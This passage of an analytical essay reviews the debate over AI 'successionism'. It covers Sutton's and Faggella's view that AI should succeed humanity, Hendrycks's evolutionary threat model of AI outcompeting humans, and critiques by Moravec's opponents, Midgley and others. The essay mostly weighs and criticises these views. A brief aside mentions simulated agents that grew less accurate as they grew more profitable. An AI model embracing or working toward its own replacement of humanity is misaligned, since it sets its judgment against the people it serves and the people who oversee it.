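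The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that, from "the point of view of the Universe", one individual's good matters no more than another's. By that standard, human interests matter as much as similar interests in a machine. The standard gives no reason to prefer a later stage to an earlier one.

Patel objected that kinship is little reason to welcome a successor. The Nazis were human, but people would rightly worry about a future generation of Nazis taking power. Likewise, a Russian who disliked the tsar had reason to ask what kind of revolution would overthrow him. Patel suggested giving AI robust values such as honesty, as parents do with their children without trying to plan their lives. Sutton doubted that everyone can agree on any values, but said that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". This fits badly with his first argument, because if nobody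 can stop succession, people who object to it have no way to refuse.

In *The future of AI* (February 2026), Sutton argues that if AI is the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Courage is a sensible response to anything inevitable, but pride makes sense only if the thing is also good, and its inevitability cannot show that it is.

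### Hendrycks's reply

Hendrycks thinks succession is likely by default and finds it "deeply alarming" that some thinkers welcome it. He first accuses them of confusing evolution with progress. The fact that natural selection produces something is no reason to welcome it. Evolution gave humans a strong appetite for sugar and fat, which makes them prone to obesity where food is plentiful. It also encouraged xenophobia by favouring people who preferred their own kin. Societies need norms to restrain such tendencies, just as markets need rules against fraud and monopoly.

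This is a sound answer to Page's talk of a "natural" next step, but it only partly answers Sutton, who bases his optimism on design replacing replication. To answer Sutton fully, Hendrycks also has to show that designed minds would still compete and that competition would determine which designs spread. He argues for this elsewhere in his paper, and Boudry and Friederich dispute it.

His second argument is that restraining evolution could be good for our AI successors as well as for us. Competing species have evolved claws, shells, toxins and camouflage against one another, often without ending up any better off than their ancestors. Trees in a forest also waste resources by competing for light. If every tree stopped at half its height, each would receive about as much light as before and save a great deal of wood, but a tree that stopped alone would die in the shade. Hendrycks fears that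 AI systems could end up in a similar perpetual conflict and might suffer in it.

Moravec answered part of this when he told Platt that robots in space would seldom go to war, because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces". He may be right about open warfare, but competition can waste resources without any fighting, as it does when trees in a forest use wood to grow taller than their neighbors.

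An advocate of succession could also reply that machines cannot suffer, but machines that cannot fare badly may not be able to fare well either, and it would then be hard to say who benefited from humanity's replacement. Hendrycks's argument is effective because his opponents need the successors to have lives that matter, and such lives can go badly.

Hendrycks's third argument is against haste. He accepts his opponents' cosmic perspective for the sake of argument, and estimates that slowing AI down would lose them at most a few colonised galaxies a year, while rushing could ruin the entire future. Suppose that four billion galaxies are within reach and that each year of delay puts three of them out of reach. A ten-year delay would lose 30 galaxies, or about one in 130 million, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of losing everything by more than that. The philosopher Nick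 Bostrom, whose 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" Hendrycks cites, calculated that reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify waiting more than ten million years.

The arithmetic is convincing only to people who care about the total value of the future. About 60 million people die every year, and anyone who hopes that AI will soon cure most diseases will consider those deaths a much greater loss from delay than a few distant galaxies. That is a reason to build helpful AI quickly, but not to replace the people its cures would save.

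### Advocates of succession in 2025 and 2026

In an October 2025 essay for the Wall Street Journal, the author David A. Price named Sutton's camp the "cheerful apocalyptics". Price was used to optimists, who think AI will serve human interests, and doomers, who want to halt it. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports that he was surprised to meet people who asked why it would matter if machines replaced humans. An extract in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* describes this as a niche position with some influential believers.

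The writer Dan Faggella goes further than Sutton. According to Shapiro (2026) in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Faggella thinks humans have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. He values "potentia", which Shapiro understands as the spark of life. Shapiro used to believe something similar and still finds the arguments compelling, partly because there is no scientific reason why humans must always be superior to machines. That supports the prediction but not the duty. Even if people had a duty to create such a species, they would need a further reason to step aside, since parents have no duty to step aside for gifted children.

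On 5 October 2026 Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing more to do. Torres (2026) writes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace humanity, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying. That interpretation is plausible, although Musk did not say what should happen to people afterwards. If it is correct, he has moved towards the view he once disputed with Page.

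Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, warns that people debating successors such as these overlook a larger group. Many people in Silicon Valley reject replacement by AI but hope that transformed humans, such as people who have uploaded their minds to computers, will displace the biological species. The two programmes may differ very little for anyone who wants to remain an ordinary human. Moravec belongs to both camps, since he told Platt that people can change themselves and also build "robot children".

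In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit offers an evolutionary explanation of why such views spread. He argues that people distressed by the prospect of replacement can relieve the distress by adopting ideas that make replacement seem acceptable, such as the idea that humanity is cruel and irrational, so its loss would matter less. Sutton's remark that humanity's record is poor fits this description. Kulveit's explanation does not show that the remark is false, since people can also take comfort in true beliefs. Hendrycks used Nazism to show that an idea can spread at the expense of those who hold it, and Kulveit's explanation extends that point.

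### Moravec's early critics

According to Platt, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Platt does not give Weizenbaum's reasons. Weizenbaum had left Nazi Germany as a boy, so he presumably did not make the comparison lightly, but it is unfair to Moravec's intentions. Moravec wanted the state to support every human being in comfort, and he urged no violence. At most, the books are similar in that both authors look forward to the disappearance of a human population.

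Weizenbaum made a more useful criticism in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), where he called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience". It applies well to Moravec's rolling boulder and to the engineer Teslo met, but only partly to Hendrycks. He calls evolution by natural selection "assured" once its conditions hold, but he says so to make companies and governments act.

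The mathematician Roger Penrose reviewed Moravec's book at length in the New York Review of Books and twice called some of its ideas "horrific", as Platt also reports. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose had argued that human understanding, especially in mathematics, involves something that no computation can reproduce. If so, machines could never fully match people, which would cast doubt on both Moravec's forecast and Hendrycks's. This half of Penrose's case is much less convincing now that AI systems solve research problems in mathematics.

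The other half concerns consciousness, and the success of AI does not refute it. A machine could outperform people at everything and still experience nothing. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander imagines an AI that kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips, but has no consciousness, art or interest in philosophy. Such a successor would be a disaster even by Sutton's standards. This possibility does not weaken Hendrycks's prediction, because an agent can compete without feeling anything, and it strengthens his objection to those who would welcome being replaced by machines.

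On 1 April 2000 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter brought several people in this debate together at Stanford for a panel called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Bill Joy, whose warning Wired had just published, wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research. Moravec replied that most of the apprehension came from fear of change. He said that dynamite is widely available and society copes with those who misuse it, much as an immune system copes with germs. If someone released an engineered disease, he argued, the people working on a defence would outnumber those who had made it by a thousand to one.

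Moravec also thought there was essentially no chance of stopping these technologies, because a company that improves its process even slightly grows by taking business from its competitors. Hendrycks agrees with him about the competitive pressure and with Joy about the danger. The comparison with an immune system applies less well to the agents Hendrycks describes, because companies would have chosen them and come to depend on them. Moravec expected people to sort through the new possibilities partly by trial and error, which requires that some people survive the errors.

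Moravec argued that change was worthwhile, quoting the space pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's remark that Earth is the cradle of mankind, but mankind cannot live in the cradle forever. The metaphor fits space travel better than the replacement of humans by machines, because a child who leaves the cradle is still the same child.

### Evolution as an escalator

The philosopher Mary Midgley attacked the assumption behind much of this optimism in *Evolution as a Religion* (1985). She used the term "escalator fallacy" for the belief that evolution is a steady upward movement that can be projected into the future to predict what will come after humanity. She associated this belief with Jean-Baptiste Lamarck and Herbert Spencer. Darwin's own theory, she argued, suggests a bush that branches in many directions and has no top. One of her examples was a scientist's forecast that a new species, "Omega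 man", would eventually transcend humans, perhaps with mechanical help.

Boudry and Friederich make a similar charge against the older predictions about machines, just after quoting Butler's letter. They say many of the earlier authors thought that natural selection drives life towards greater complexity and intelligence, and that machines therefore had to be the next stage.

The charge fits a literal reading of Butler's letter, in which a mechanical kingdom follows the mineral, vegetable and animal ones. That sequence closely resembles Sutton's four stages, though Butler was at least half joking. The charge fits Moravec less well. He told Platt that evolution is "the selection and growth of information", which does sound like steady progress. But in *Mind Children* he calls Darwinian evolution blind to the future and urges people to guide it with their own limited foresight, so on that account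 the improvement comes from human choices.

Boudry and Friederich end by suggesting that superintelligent machines would continue a historical trend in which intelligence has increasingly taken over from blind selection, for instance where societies codify laws and languages that once grew unplanned. They call this suggestion tentative and speculative. It is a claim about history and does not assume that evolution has a goal, but like the escalator, it extends a past trend to machines that do not yet exist.

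Hendrycks mostly avoids the fallacy. In the caption to a diagram of evolution in several fields, he notes that the arrow indicates time and not necessarily superiority. He also compares future AI systems to an invasive species. Rats that exterminate an island's birds are fitter there than the birds, but people do not consider this an improvement. He is less careful when he quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks humanity may be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". Hinton means this as a warning, but the phrase still suggests that humans are one step in a single process.

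Hendrycks's claim that AI systems will be more capable and fitter than humans "no matter the dimension" may also contain a trace of the escalator. But his reasons for it concern hardware and software rather than any direction in evolution, so Midgley's criticism does not affect them. Microprocessors run at least a million times faster than neurons, and a machine that thought a million times faster than a person would do eleven days of human thinking every second. It could also read everything written on a subject, cooperate with millions of others and copy itself exactly, whereas a human takes nine months to produce a child and about twenty years to raise it.

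Fitness depends on the surroundings, so a more capable machine is not necessarily a fitter one. Fish that live in dark caves often lose their eyes, because sight uses energy and doesn't help them there. In the simulated market where agents paid for every word, they became less accurate as they became more profitable. A machine that surpassed people at every task could still spread slowly if it cost too much or frightened its buyers. Hendrycks has to assume that selection rewards ability in general to move from greater capability to greater fitness in every respect, and that is close to what Boudry and Friederich criticise in the older writers.

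He could drop the assumption without weakening his argument much. The argument requires only that AI systems become better at the work for which companies and armies compete, and he can defend that one task at a time. Any tasks at which AI systems didn't become better would then matter, because machines would still need people for them. One is self-maintenance. A person can live on food and water and recover from many injuries unaided, whereas an AI system stops working when its chips fail and nobody replaces them.
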